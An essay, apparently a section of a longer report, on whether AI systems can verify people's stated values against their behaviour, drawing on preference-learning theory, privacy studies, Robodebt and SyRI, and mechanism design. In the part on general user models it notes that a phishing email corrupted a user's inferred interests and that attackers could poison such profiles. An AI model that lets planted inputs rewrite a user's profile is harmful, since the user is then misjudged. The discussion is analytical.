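Behavior can also fail to reveal a mistake. Suppose Nora uses a nicotine spray that stops her cravings on 40 percent of days, but she remembers half of its failures as successes, so she thinks it works on 70 percent of days. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that someone with this bias behaves exactly like an unbiased person with a better spray. If the insurer sees only which product Nora uses, it can't tell whether she is mistaken, however much data it collects, and it may decide that someone who sticks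 with a poor spray isn't serious about quitting. It could detect the mistake if it also knew how often the spray worked.

An active test can reveal a different bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more confident they are. The observer makes the chosen option fail repeatedly and watches who stops choosing it. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, the test took 16 to 27 rounds. They consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real users, and say that observers should never fabricate outcomes.

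A crude survey question can also create a gap between words and deeds. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking* points out that the usual estimate of 70 percent of smokers wanting to quit often relies on one yes-or-no question or counts people who chose the middle of a scale. It recommends combining answers to several questions, such as how strongly people want to quit, whether they have a plan, whether they expect to be smoking in future and whether they have tried to stop before. If Nora answered all of these, the insurer could tell whether she firmly intends to quit or only vaguely wishes to.

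### Honest words that conflict with honest choices

Nora's trouble finding the right words is common. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an AI agent that knew nothing about a person predicted 65 percent of her later choices. This rose to 71 percent when the agent had her written instructions and to 74 percent when it had her earlier choices. Two earlier choices could predict as well as the instructions only if the lotteries were closely matched, because nearly everyone chooses the same way when one lottery is clearly better.

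The participants' instructions worked less well mainly because people left things out. When Ellis and Huang had an AI model write instructions based on each person's choices, an agent using them got 73 percent right. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239.

People had the most trouble describing preferences that break the standard theory of choice under risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The theory rules this out because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Among people who never showed such patterns, instructions and choices worked about equally well. The advantage of choices grew with the number of such patterns a person showed.

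The experiment tested communication, and nobody in it had a reason to lie, so it is a useful measure of how often honest words and choices conflict. The agent that used the instructions and the agent that used the choices made different predictions in 25 percent of cases. A system that treated each conflict as a sign of lying would make an accusation in all of those cases.

When an agent had both sources and they conflicted, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent. The participants couldn't reliably say which source to trust either. When one agent predicted their choices better, only 56 percent of participants picked it to choose for them, which is not significantly better than guessing.

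The system can also create a conflict by misunderstanding what a choice was about. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, showed language models up to 40 choices by a user who always preferred options that combined a value, such as avoiding harm, with a surface feature, such as formal language. They then put the value and the feature in separate options and asked which the user would choose. Nine models picked the option with the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More examples didn't help, and an explicit instruction to follow the value raised the figure only to 33 percent.

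The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test is also deliberately hard, because the value and the feature explained the examples equally well. Even so, it shows how an honest person could fail a check. Suppose Ines always studies in quiet rooms with large windows instead of noisy rooms without any. If the scheduler infers that she likes windows, it will predict that she prefers a noisy café with large windows to a quiet basement, and it may mark her claim to value quiet as false.

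### Any preference can explain any behavior

More data and better models would reduce such errors, but they can't remove the underlying ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. The planner is a complete rationality model that includes all her biases. A pair fits her behavior π if

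p(R) = π.

Every reward function R fits the observed behavior π under some planner, because a planner can produce π whatever R is. Nora could want to quit smoking, smoke more or become an astronaut, and in each case some planner would have her buy a pack a day.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Every fitting pair reproduces the person's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

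| What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She acts the same way whatever she wants |
| The opposite of everything she does | As badly as possible |

A more reasonable explanation is that Nora wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings when she is tired or stressed. Writing this explanation as a program takes more code, because the program has to specify when she gives in and how strong each craving must be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that more reasonable explanations take longer programs, but they don't prove it. Their example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain why anchoring seems to affect her more when she buys chocolate than wine.

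Simplicity can't even determine whether Nora wants to smoke or to quit. Take any explanation that fits, reverse everything she wants, and have the planner reverse it again before she acts. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed explanation predicts the same behavior and needs only a few more instructions, assuming no one designed the programming language to favor a particular answer.

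Watching someone in new situations helps only if the analyst already has a suitable rationality model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a standard model, an analyst can fit behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The fit is no evidence that these are her real rewards, and he may make wrong predictions when her circumstances change. If the model is right, observing her in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the comparisons developers use to train chatbots can produce useful systems but only partly identify what people want.

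Whether a system concludes from the same behavior that someone lied therefore depends on its rationality model. If the insurer assumes that people choose perfectly, it will conclude from Nora's purchases that she doesn't really want to quit. If it allows for weakness of will, her purchases are consistent with what she said. If it assumes that she always chooses as badly as possible, it will doubt her only if she says that she likes smoking.

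Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice. She holds a very strong hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want money and think she is likely to win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. If she says afterwards that she was trying to lose, her decision to stay in can't show that she is lying. Other people could learn more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would still rely on their own assumptions about how people think.

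Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as rational and can't be learned from observation. People often agree about what others want, so they must share many such assumptions. A developer could build these into a value learner, which would rule out the absurd explanations, but reasonable people would still disagree about smokers.

### When one person wants two things

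One disagreement is about which preference to follow when a person's own preferences conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that he should refill the bowl, while the guest hopes he will take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. If a video appeals to her impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Suppose each video takes time worth 1 to Ruth and gives her 1.5 as long as she wants to keep watching. One evening she wants to watch seven videos and does, gaining 3.5. On another she wants only five, but impulse keeps her there for two more. She gains 2.5 from the first five and loses 2 on the others, for a net gain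 of 0.5. The platform records seven videos on both evenings.

If the platform made its videos harder to resist, so that Ruth usually watched three too many, she would lose 0.5 on such evenings. If every evening were like that, her thoughtful self would do better to delete the app. The platform would see her watch more and more and then suddenly leave. If she had told it all along that she wanted to watch less, a check against her viewing record would have marked her as a liar.

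Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones. That is a normative assumption, and another designer might think that Ruth enjoys what she does in the evenings and is only describing who she would like to be. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a wider problem for economics, which traditionally assumed that people have consistent preferences that don't depend on irrelevant features of the situation, although experiments have shown that their choices often do. If Ruth prefers to stop when she thinks about it at breakfast and to continue when a new video starts, she may have no single preference to lie about.

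### Using words to interpret the behavior that checks them

One objection to checking words against behavior is that if behavior can't settle what people value, a system has to rely partly on what they say. But if it uses their statements to interpret their behavior, the behavior is no longer an independent check on those statements. When Nora says she wants to quit, the insurer classifies her smoking as weakness of will. Her smoking then fits her statement, but it would fit just as well if she were lying.

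The insurer could ask Nora how rational she is, but she could lie about that too. Even honest answers would be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases.

Even if behavior doesn't identify Ruth's preferences, it can rule out false reports that would benefit her, but how many it rules out depends on how readily people act on their preferences. In the simple model of her trips to the library, she refused a walk that took an effort of 0.6, so she could claim to value quiet at no more than 0.6. This cut the most she could get by lying from 15.4 hours to 10.9. But suppose people tend to put things off, and go only if quiet is worth at least 1.5 times the effort. Ruth might then value quiet at up to 0.9, and by claiming 0.9 she could get 14.4 hours.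 Her record would still rule out a claim of 1, but that would remove only one of the 7.4 hours she could gain by lying. If people went only when quiet was worth twice the effort, her record would rule out no claims.

The reply therefore works only if the designer can set an upper limit on how irrational people might be. She can avoid circular reasoning by basing this limit on something other than the statements she wants to check. For example, she could observe how often people fail to collect a cash prize that is plainly worth the trip. She would still have to assume that Ruth puts off going to the library about as much as other people put off collecting money.

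Behavior is a much better check on statements about behavior. *Financial incentives for maintaining postpartum smoking abstinence* describes a trial of payments to help new mothers stay off cigarettes. Three to four years later, 88 participants said they weren't smoking, and all 56 of them who took a breath test passed. But *Effectiveness of eHealth Smoking Cessation Interventions* notes that while some studies have found self-reports mostly accurate, others in clinics found that many people who said they had quit failed a test. The insurer could avoid the question of Nora's wishes by giving the discount only to people who pass such a test. But then it wouldn't learn which smokers want help, and the money would go mainly to those who find it easiest to quit.

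One can also compare what people say when something depends on their answer with what they say when nothing does. In *Comparative and Cost Effectiveness of Telemedicine Versus Telephone Counseling for Smoking Cessation*, researchers paid $50 for a saliva sample from people who said they had stopped smoking, but didn't mention the money until after people had answered. The $50 therefore gave them no reason to say they had quit.

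The insurer could tell a random half of its smokers about the discount after asking whether they want to quit, and tell the other half before asking. Suppose 68 percent say yes in the first group and 80 percent in the second. The discount then accounts for 12 of every 80 yes answers in the second group, or 15 percent. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so this calculation doesn't require a rationality model of smoking and avoids the circle. However, it assumes that the discount changed what people said and not what they wanted, and some smokers might really decide to quit because of the discount.

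The comparison measures how common lying is but doesn't identify who lied. The insurer would know that the discount had produced about one in seven of the yes answers, but not whether Nora's was one of them. Knowing the rate could still help it decide whether checking individuals was worth the false alarms it would cause.

Answers that have no consequences aren't always accurate either. *Nudging to donate organs* cites a study in which most consumers said they would stop buying a brand if its makers used child labor, but significantly fewer did. People may say such things to look good, or because they haven't thought about what they would have to give up. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) offers a statistical model that allows for bias in what people say. In the model, people's statements and choices are linked only because both depend on the same hidden traits, and the analyst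 has to assume that link.

A value learner would also find it hard to convince people that nothing depends on their answers. If Nora suspects that the insurer will use today's answer to set her next premium, she has a reason to lie.

### A lie detector for values

Armstrong has separately suggested looking for signs of lying in the statements themselves. A developer would train an AI system to recognize lies about facts, where the truth can be established, and then apply it to statements about values. He argues that people have a mental model of their own values, so their values feel like facts to them. They should therefore show the same hesitation and discomfort when they misstate a value as when they misstate a fact.

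This would avoid the circularity, because the detector wouldn't need to interpret anyone's choices. It would also test the right thing, which is whether the speaker is sincere. If Nora sincerely wants to quit and keeps failing, the detector should not flag her statement, even though her purchases look like a liar's. But because it tests only sincerity, the detector couldn't show that what someone says about her values is correct. Someone who sincerely believes that she cares about animals, and never notices how little she does for them, would pass.

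The main uncertainty is whether lies about values resemble lies about facts. Armstrong presents this resemblance as another normative assumption. A lie about a fact contradicts something definite that the speaker remembers. But Nora may have mixed feelings about smoking, and when she says she wants to quit, she may be exaggerating one of them rather than inventing it. She might then show few signs of lying, while an honest person who felt ashamed of smoking might show many. Typed answers would also give the detector less evidence, since they leave out facial expressions and audible hesitation.

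Researchers could partly test the idea by giving participants preferences that are known in advance. For example, they could pay participants $5 for each red token and $1 for each blue one, then offer some of them a bonus for convincing a listener that they want blue tokens. The researchers would know which claims were false and could count how many the detector caught. But compared with lying about wanting to quit, lying about tokens may feel more like lying about a fact, so success in the laboratory wouldn't show that the detector could tell whether Nora was lying.

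## What does checking cost in privacy, and how little can be observed?

To tell whether Nora lied about wanting to quit, her insurer would need to know whether she can afford nicotine patches, how far she lives from a clinic, and whether she smokes at home or only at parties. Testing each innocent explanation would require another kind of record. Honest smokers would have to hand over those records too, because the insurer doesn't know in advance who is honest.

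### Watching everything to learn a few preferences

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that could supply many such records at once. A general user model is a set of plain-language statements about a person, which software infers from her computer use. The system takes screenshots as she types and clicks, and reads her notifications. One AI model describes what is on the screen, and another proposes statements about her, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. The system then looks up related statements and revises them. In one example, it had given a 6 to the statement that a user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. When he sent a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, it gave a 10 to the statement that such recipes regularly distracted him.

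Shaikh and colleagues built the system to help its users. For example, the first author's assistant looked for a place to rent a suit after it saw a wedding invitation. But many of the statements describe preferences, so a value learner could compare them with what people claim to want.

In a test on 18 people's last 200 emails, participants judged 76 percent of the statements accurate, including all the highest-confidence ones. A checker that used only the highest-confidence statements might therefore raise few false alarms, although participants judged only 180 statements from the full system. Some statements would interest others more than a checker. For example, the system inferred from one participant's delivery emails that they valued convenience and would pay for it, which a seller would want to know when setting a price.

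A filter is supposed to keep out anything the user would not expect the system to record. What it excludes depends on the kind of information, whom it concerns and who would receive it. To apply these criteria, the filter itself uses private information that the system has already stored, for example that a professor discusses money only with his spouse.

Participants still flagged 7 of the 180 statements as violating their privacy. One participant was surprised that the system had named friends, who had not agreed to take part. Another three violations came from a participant whose system had read a phishing email and treated its subject as one of the participant's interests. Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this weakness. In the flat, Ruth could send Ines a few invitations to loud parties to make it look as if Ines cared less about quiet.

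The design keeps the model on the user's own device and under her control, which protects her from outsiders as long as the model is used only on her behalf. A scheduler that used the model to check her claims would need access to at least some of its contents, and she could no longer be free to edit them.

### How people react to what a system infers

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to conversations with ChatGPT. Someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave has said nothing about her job or her relationship with her manager, but a language model can guess at both. The researchers showed 18 regular users what a model had inferred from their chat histories, and the users rated 215 of these inferences.

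Most of the 18 users reacted with curiosity. Average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They judged 166 of the inferences accurate, and 15 of these made them uncomfortable by revealing something sensitive, such as unpublished research or legal records related to gender identity. Another 22 inferences were wrong and also made them uncomfortable. In one case, the model took a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the user.

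Comfort depended on surprise as well as content. Intrusive inferences got an average comfort rating of 1.74 when they were surprising and 3.17 when they were expected. A flatmate who knows that the scheduler reads her library log may therefore mind less than one who finds out later, even if the log contains the same visits.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. One participant said they had chosen to give up privacy because the help with writing emails was worth it. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about using the inferences to catch people lying. That use offers the person little in return, so the ratings for the platform are probably a poor guide to how people would feel about it. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and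 15 of them used it every day.

### What people lose when a system watches them

A record collected for one purpose usually reveals other things too. The scheduler can use Ruth's library log to estimate how much she values quiet, but the log also shows which evenings she was out, and perhaps that she always arrives when a particular support group meets. Twelve participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected to inferences about a part of their lives they considered separate from their use of ChatGPT. One used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or feelings.

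People who expect this may change what they do, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. If Ruth stops going to the support group so that it won't appear in her log, she loses something unrelated to quiet hours. Her record also becomes less accurate, because the scheduler will count the missing visits as evidence that she cares less about quiet. Many of Cen and colleagues' participants said they adapted their behavior to algorithms, but some were trying to teach the system their tastes, so their answers don't measure self-censorship. Monteiro and colleagues measured discomfort in a single 90-minute session, which doesn't show whether anyone told ChatGPT less afterwards.

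Whoever holds the record also gains power over the person it describes. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, quote a lawsuit that Texas and other states brought against Google over its advertising auctions. The rules encouraged advertisers to bid what an ad was worth to them, and the states allege that Google then used those bids to set each advertiser's minimum price in later auctions. If the allegation is true, bidding truthfully was the best strategy in each auction taken alone, but it led advertisers to pay more in later ones. Similarly, a flatmate who proves how badly she needs quiet could be charged more if the scheduler ever starts charging for the room.

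Making the check voluntary protects people less than it seems to, because a skeptical scheduler treats a missing log as a bad one. The pressure to share a log is greatest on people who have both a strong claim and a strong reason for privacy. Suppose Ines goes to the library both to study and to get away from an abusive former partner, who must not learn her routine. She can keep her log private and lose her hours, or share it to get her hours and depend on the scheduler to keep it safe. Ruth gives up much less by sharing her log, since it would reveal only that she places little value on quiet.

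### Two governments that cross-checked

Two public systems show what can happen when a powerful institution compares people's statements with other records. Both checked facts, such as a person's earnings or address, rather than preferences, which are harder to check because no record shows them directly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, the scheme looked for unexplained differences between the income people had reported and the tax office's figures, and calculated some debts by averaging the tax office's figures. According to text from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the agency took the amount an employer had declared, often for the whole period of employment, and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period.

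Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. In the other half she had no work, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. If her employer recorded $26,000 for the full year, averaging would give her $1,000 in every fortnight, and she would seem to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. Her reports and the employer's total are both correct, but averaging wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount every fortnight. A check on preferences relies on a rationality model to connect the record to the claim, and that model is usually much less certain than arithmetic about wages.

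The people the scheme flagged also had to go online and explain the difference themselves. Those who didn't respond could end up with a debt based on averaging. A federal court found the averaging unlawful in 2019, SBS reported. The next year the government settled a class action and, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

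The commission recommended that governments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. People penalized by a value learner for mismatches would need the same protections. Someone like Nora would also need an explanation of why the system inferred that she didn't want what she said she wanted.

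The Dutch government's fraud-detection system, SyRI, linked files from benefit offices, municipalities, the tax authority and other bodies. It gave people points for each suspicious indicator, with more for less probable ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cutoff for possible investigation. An earlier Dutch project came closer to checking behavior. In 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' water use with their declared living arrangements, since someone living alone should use less water than two people would.

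The Hague District Court's *ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878* (2020) struck down the law behind SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need. But the law allowed the system to process 17 broad categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data they left out. The authorities could store a risk report for two years without telling the person concerned. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used.

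The government had kept SyRI's indicators secret for the usual reason, that people who knew them could adjust their behavior to avoid them. But the secrecy also meant the Hague District Court couldn't verify how the system worked. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court couldn't tell whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants. The court didn't forbid cross-checking in general. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which officials had compared limited data using objective criteria.

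The court left open whether SyRI also violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, but it relied on some of the same principles. The GDPR, as it took effect in 2018, requires data minimization, so an organization may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards permits them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the court's view, even a risk report that led to no penalty significantly affected a person's private life.

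Setting a flat's quiet hours may not be a serious enough decision to fall under the rule on automated decisions, but setting an insurance premium could be. Data minimization applies to both whenever a company processes the data. If a scheduling system only has to check whether Ines made six visits last month, the company will struggle to justify taking screenshots of everything she does.

### Asking only what the outcome depends on

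Haupt and Hitzig turn a similar idea into an exact test. They imagine a designer who finds out people's types gradually through a series of questions. Her procedure is contextually private if she can tell two of a person's possible types apart only when they would lead to different outcomes, given everyone else's types. Write f(t, s) for the outcome when one person has type t and the others have types s. If the procedure ever distinguishes t from t′ while the others have types s, then it must be true that

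f(t, s) ≠ f(t′, s).

Suppose the scheduler gives extra hours to everyone with at least six library visits. Someone with 9 visits and someone with 14 get the same result, so a scheduler that reads the exact number collects more information than it needs. It needs only a yes or no from the library on whether the person has made at least six visits.

When one person's outcome depends on another's type, it can be impossible to pass the test. Suppose a room has a window desk and a corner desk, and Ines and Ruth each have a favorite. If they want different desks, each gets her favorite. If both want the window desk, Ines gets it, and if both want the corner desk, Ruth gets it.

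| Ines wants | Ruth wants | Ines gets | Ruth gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Window | Window | Corner |
| Window | Corner | Window | Corner |
| Corner | Corner | Window | Corner |
| Corner | Window | Corner | Window |

If the scheduler asks Ines first and she wants the window, it can stop. If she wants the corner, it must also ask Ruth. Suppose Ruth wants the corner too. Ines then gets the window desk, as she would have if she had wanted it, so the scheduler has learned her preference for nothing. Asking Ruth first causes the same problem in reverse, because when both want the window, the scheduler learns Ruth's preference unnecessarily. (Haupt and Hitzig's explanation of this example says that asking the first person first violates the second person's privacy, but by their definition it violates the first person's.)

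The scheduler could instead let Ines choose a desk and give Ruth the other. It would then learn only which desk Ines wants, which it needs to know to assign the desks. Haupt and Hitzig show that with two people and two objects, letting one person choose first is the only efficient rule that passes the test. Protecting privacy this way means Ruth never gets priority.

Better technology can avoid some of these trade-offs. Suppose the flatmates bid for a parking space in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ines would pay $20, and the others $12, $9 and $5. Haupt and Hitzig prove that with three or more bidders, a scheduler that questions one named person at a time can't run this auction and pass their test. But the flatmates could answer "Would you pay more than this?" for every whole-dollar price and put each answer in a separate envelope marked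 only with the price. The scheduler opens all the $1 envelopes, then the $2 ones, and so on. At $12 it finds exactly one "yes", so it announces that price and asks the winner to come forward. It returns the remaining envelopes unopened, and never learns that Ines would have paid $20 or who made which losing bid.

Sealed answers also keep the incentives simple, because people face the same choice as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction. If the scheduler questioned them live, each question could reveal something about the others' answers and change which answer served them best. Haupt and Hitzig set that problem aside.

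Their test checks whether a rule collects more information than it uses, but not whether it should use that much. Under the flat's proportional split, any change in how much Ines values quiet changes her hours, so a scheduler that measured this to ten decimal places would pass. A designer who cares about privacy may do better with a coarser rule, such as three levels of hours, even if it fits people's needs less exactly.

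### Rationing strong claims

Limiting how often people can make each claim can discourage exaggeration without any record of their behavior. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed this method in 2007. As restated in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022), the designer faces the same kind of decision many times and knows how often each type of preference should occur. Each person must report the types in those proportions.

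Suppose only one flatmate can use the quiet room each evening, and each of them strongly needs it on about a third of evenings. Over 30 evenings, the scheduler requires each flatmate to claim a strong need exactly ten times. Suppose a claim raises Ruth's chance of getting the room by 50 percentage points, and the room is worth 3 to her when she strongly needs it and 1 otherwise. A claim then gains her 1.5 on average when she strongly needs the room and 0.5 when she doesn't. Each false claim leaves her one fewer for the evenings when she strongly needs the room, so she saves her claims for those evenings.

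Some false reports remain because needs don't follow the quota exactly. If Ruth has a strong need on 12 evenings, she must understate it on two of them, and if she has a strong need on only eight, she must exaggerate twice. When each evening's need is independent of the others, the quota forces an average of about two false reports in 30 evenings, or 7 percent. Over 300 evenings, the share falls to about 2 percent.

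Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem stated that people would lie only as often as the quota forced them to. Ball and colleagues found that this can fail when there are more than two types. Suppose that over three evenings Ruth must ask once each for quiet, music and a film, and gets whatever she asks for. She wants quiet on the first two evenings and music on the third, so she could meet the quota with one lie by asking for a film on the second evening. Her favorite is always worth 10 to her. When she wants quiet, music is worth 6 and a film nothing. When she wants music, a film is worth 8. The single lie gives her a total of 20, but she gets 24 if she lies twice, asking for music on the second evening and a film on the third.

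| What she asks for | Lies | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, film, music | 1 | 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 |
| Quiet, music, film | 2 | 10 + 6 + 8 = 24 |

She therefore prefers to lie twice. Ball and colleagues prove a looser limit on the number of lies, which is the minimum the quota requires multiplied by one less than the number of types. With three types, the limit is twice the minimum. The share of lies still shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows, so the correction doesn't invalidate the method.

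The main limitation of a quota for a value learner is that the scheduler must already know how often each person has a strong need. If Ines needs quiet on 20 evenings out of 30 and Ruth on five, a quota of ten makes Ruth exaggerate five times and prevents Ines from claiming half of the evenings she needs. A quota can reveal on which evenings Ruth needs quiet most, but not whether she needs it more than Ines does. To set different quotas, the scheduler would have to look at the flatmates' records or ask them how many evenings they need, and they would all ask for more.

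The model also assumes that needs on different evenings are independent, but before an exam Ruth may need quiet every evening for two weeks. A yearly quota could accommodate this, while a weekly one would force her to misreport. The scheduler could set quotas over long periods and consult records only once, to decide how large each quota should be. That would take far less observation than checking every claim.

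### Proving a threshold without showing the log

If the scheduler does need to know whether Ines made at least six visits, she might be able to prove it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the exact number of visits. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses such proofs to hide a designer's rule. In its simplest example, a seller commits to a secret price, and a buyer then states what the product is worth to her. If the price is higher than her stated value, the seller proves that it is, and the buyer learns nothing else about the price.

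The seller first writes the price in binary and disguises each digit. Ines does the same with her nine visits, which are 1001 in binary. She does all arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, here 23. She disguises a 1 by raising 3 to a secret power and a 0 by raising 2 to a secret power. If the secret power for the first digit is 4, she calculates 3⁴ = 81 and sends the remainder, 12.

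The scheduler can't tell which digit this represents, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12. But to pretend later that the digit was 0, Ines would have to find that power of 2, which is easy with a number as small as 23. Computer scientists believe that no existing computer could do it in a reasonable time with a large enough prime, so she can't change her number after sending it. Further messages can prove that the hidden digits make a number of at least six. Canetti and colleagues designed their examples to need little enough computation to run on a smartwatch.

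Several things would have to change before this could replace the library log. In Canetti and colleagues' method, the designer has the secret and the players reveal their types, so the roles would have to be reversed. A seller can also choose any price she likes, while Ines must not be free to make up her number of visits. The proof shows that the hidden number is at least six, but not that it is real, and Ruth could hide a nine as easily as Ines could. The library would therefore have to sign the disguised number so the scheduler would know it came from a real log. The library would still have the full record but wouldn't have to show it to the scheduler.

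Canetti and colleagues also warn that hiding players' types without a mediator or physical means such as envelopes gives players more moves and weakens the incentives to behave well. For example, a flatmate might stop halfway through the procedure if she didn't like how it was going. An earlier version of their paper included a way to hide both the rule and the types, with the same drawback.

Even a perfect proof reveals whether someone passed. If Ruth can't prove six visits, the scheduler can infer that she made fewer, and refusing to try suggests the same. By also checking for four visits and then five, the scheduler can soon work out the exact number. The proof is also no better a sign of preferences than the log, because a flatmate who goes to the library to borrow films can prove six visits too.

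The method could be useful in its original form for a system that must keep its rule secret. A government with a system like SyRI could commit to a hidden risk model, prove that the model ignored nationality, and later prove that it had applied the same model to everyone. This would answer part of the Dutch court's complaint, because outsiders could verify these properties without learning how to avoid detection. But a person with a high score still wouldn't know which facts had counted against her, so she would struggle to defend herself.

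### Should privacy count as a cost of each audit?

In the models of costly audits, a designer could estimate how much an audit harms the person's privacy and add that to the cost of carrying it out. Under Erlanson and Kleiner's voting rule, for example, she would then make fewer audits. A designer who counts only her own expenses will check too often. The UK tax authority's savings on Child Benefit similarly didn't include what its mistakes cost eligible families.

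However, some of the loss doesn't depend on the number of audits. Suppose a system has 1,000 users and audits 10 percent of them. Each audit takes $5 of staff time, and the audited user would have paid $15 to avoid it. Every user would also pay $2 to keep the system from recording her behavior. The audits cost $2,000, and the recording costs another $2,000. With larger penalties, the designer might need to audit only 1 percent of users. The audits would then cost $200, but the recording would still cost $2,000. Rare audits therefore do little for people who mind being recorded. They would gain more from a system that collected nothing until it had chosen whom to audit, and then asked those users for one month's log.

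How much privacy a person loses in an audit also depends on what information the system already has. A second copy of Ruth's library log reveals nothing new. But her log and her calendar together might show whom she meets at the library. The designer would therefore have to estimate the privacy loss from combinations of records, which is much harder than estimating it for each record separately.

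How much someone minds losing privacy is itself a preference, so people can misreport it. If the scheduler audits people less when they say they value privacy highly, Ruth has a reason to say so even if it isn't true, and checking her answer would mean looking into her private life. The designer can avoid this by assuming that everyone values privacy at the average level, but that will be too low for someone who is hiding from a former partner. Compensating people for audits would help more. Border and Sobel's tax collector gives honest people a refund after an audit to keep others from lying, and a scheduler could likewise give extra quiet hours to anyone whose claim it checked and found true. People with ordinary reasons for privacy might then welcome an audit, though no number of extra hours would make up for a serious leak.

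Some protections also apply no matter how large the benefit of checking is. In the SyRI case, the government estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody disputed the figures. The court still struck down the law, because people had no way to find out whether the system was treating them properly.
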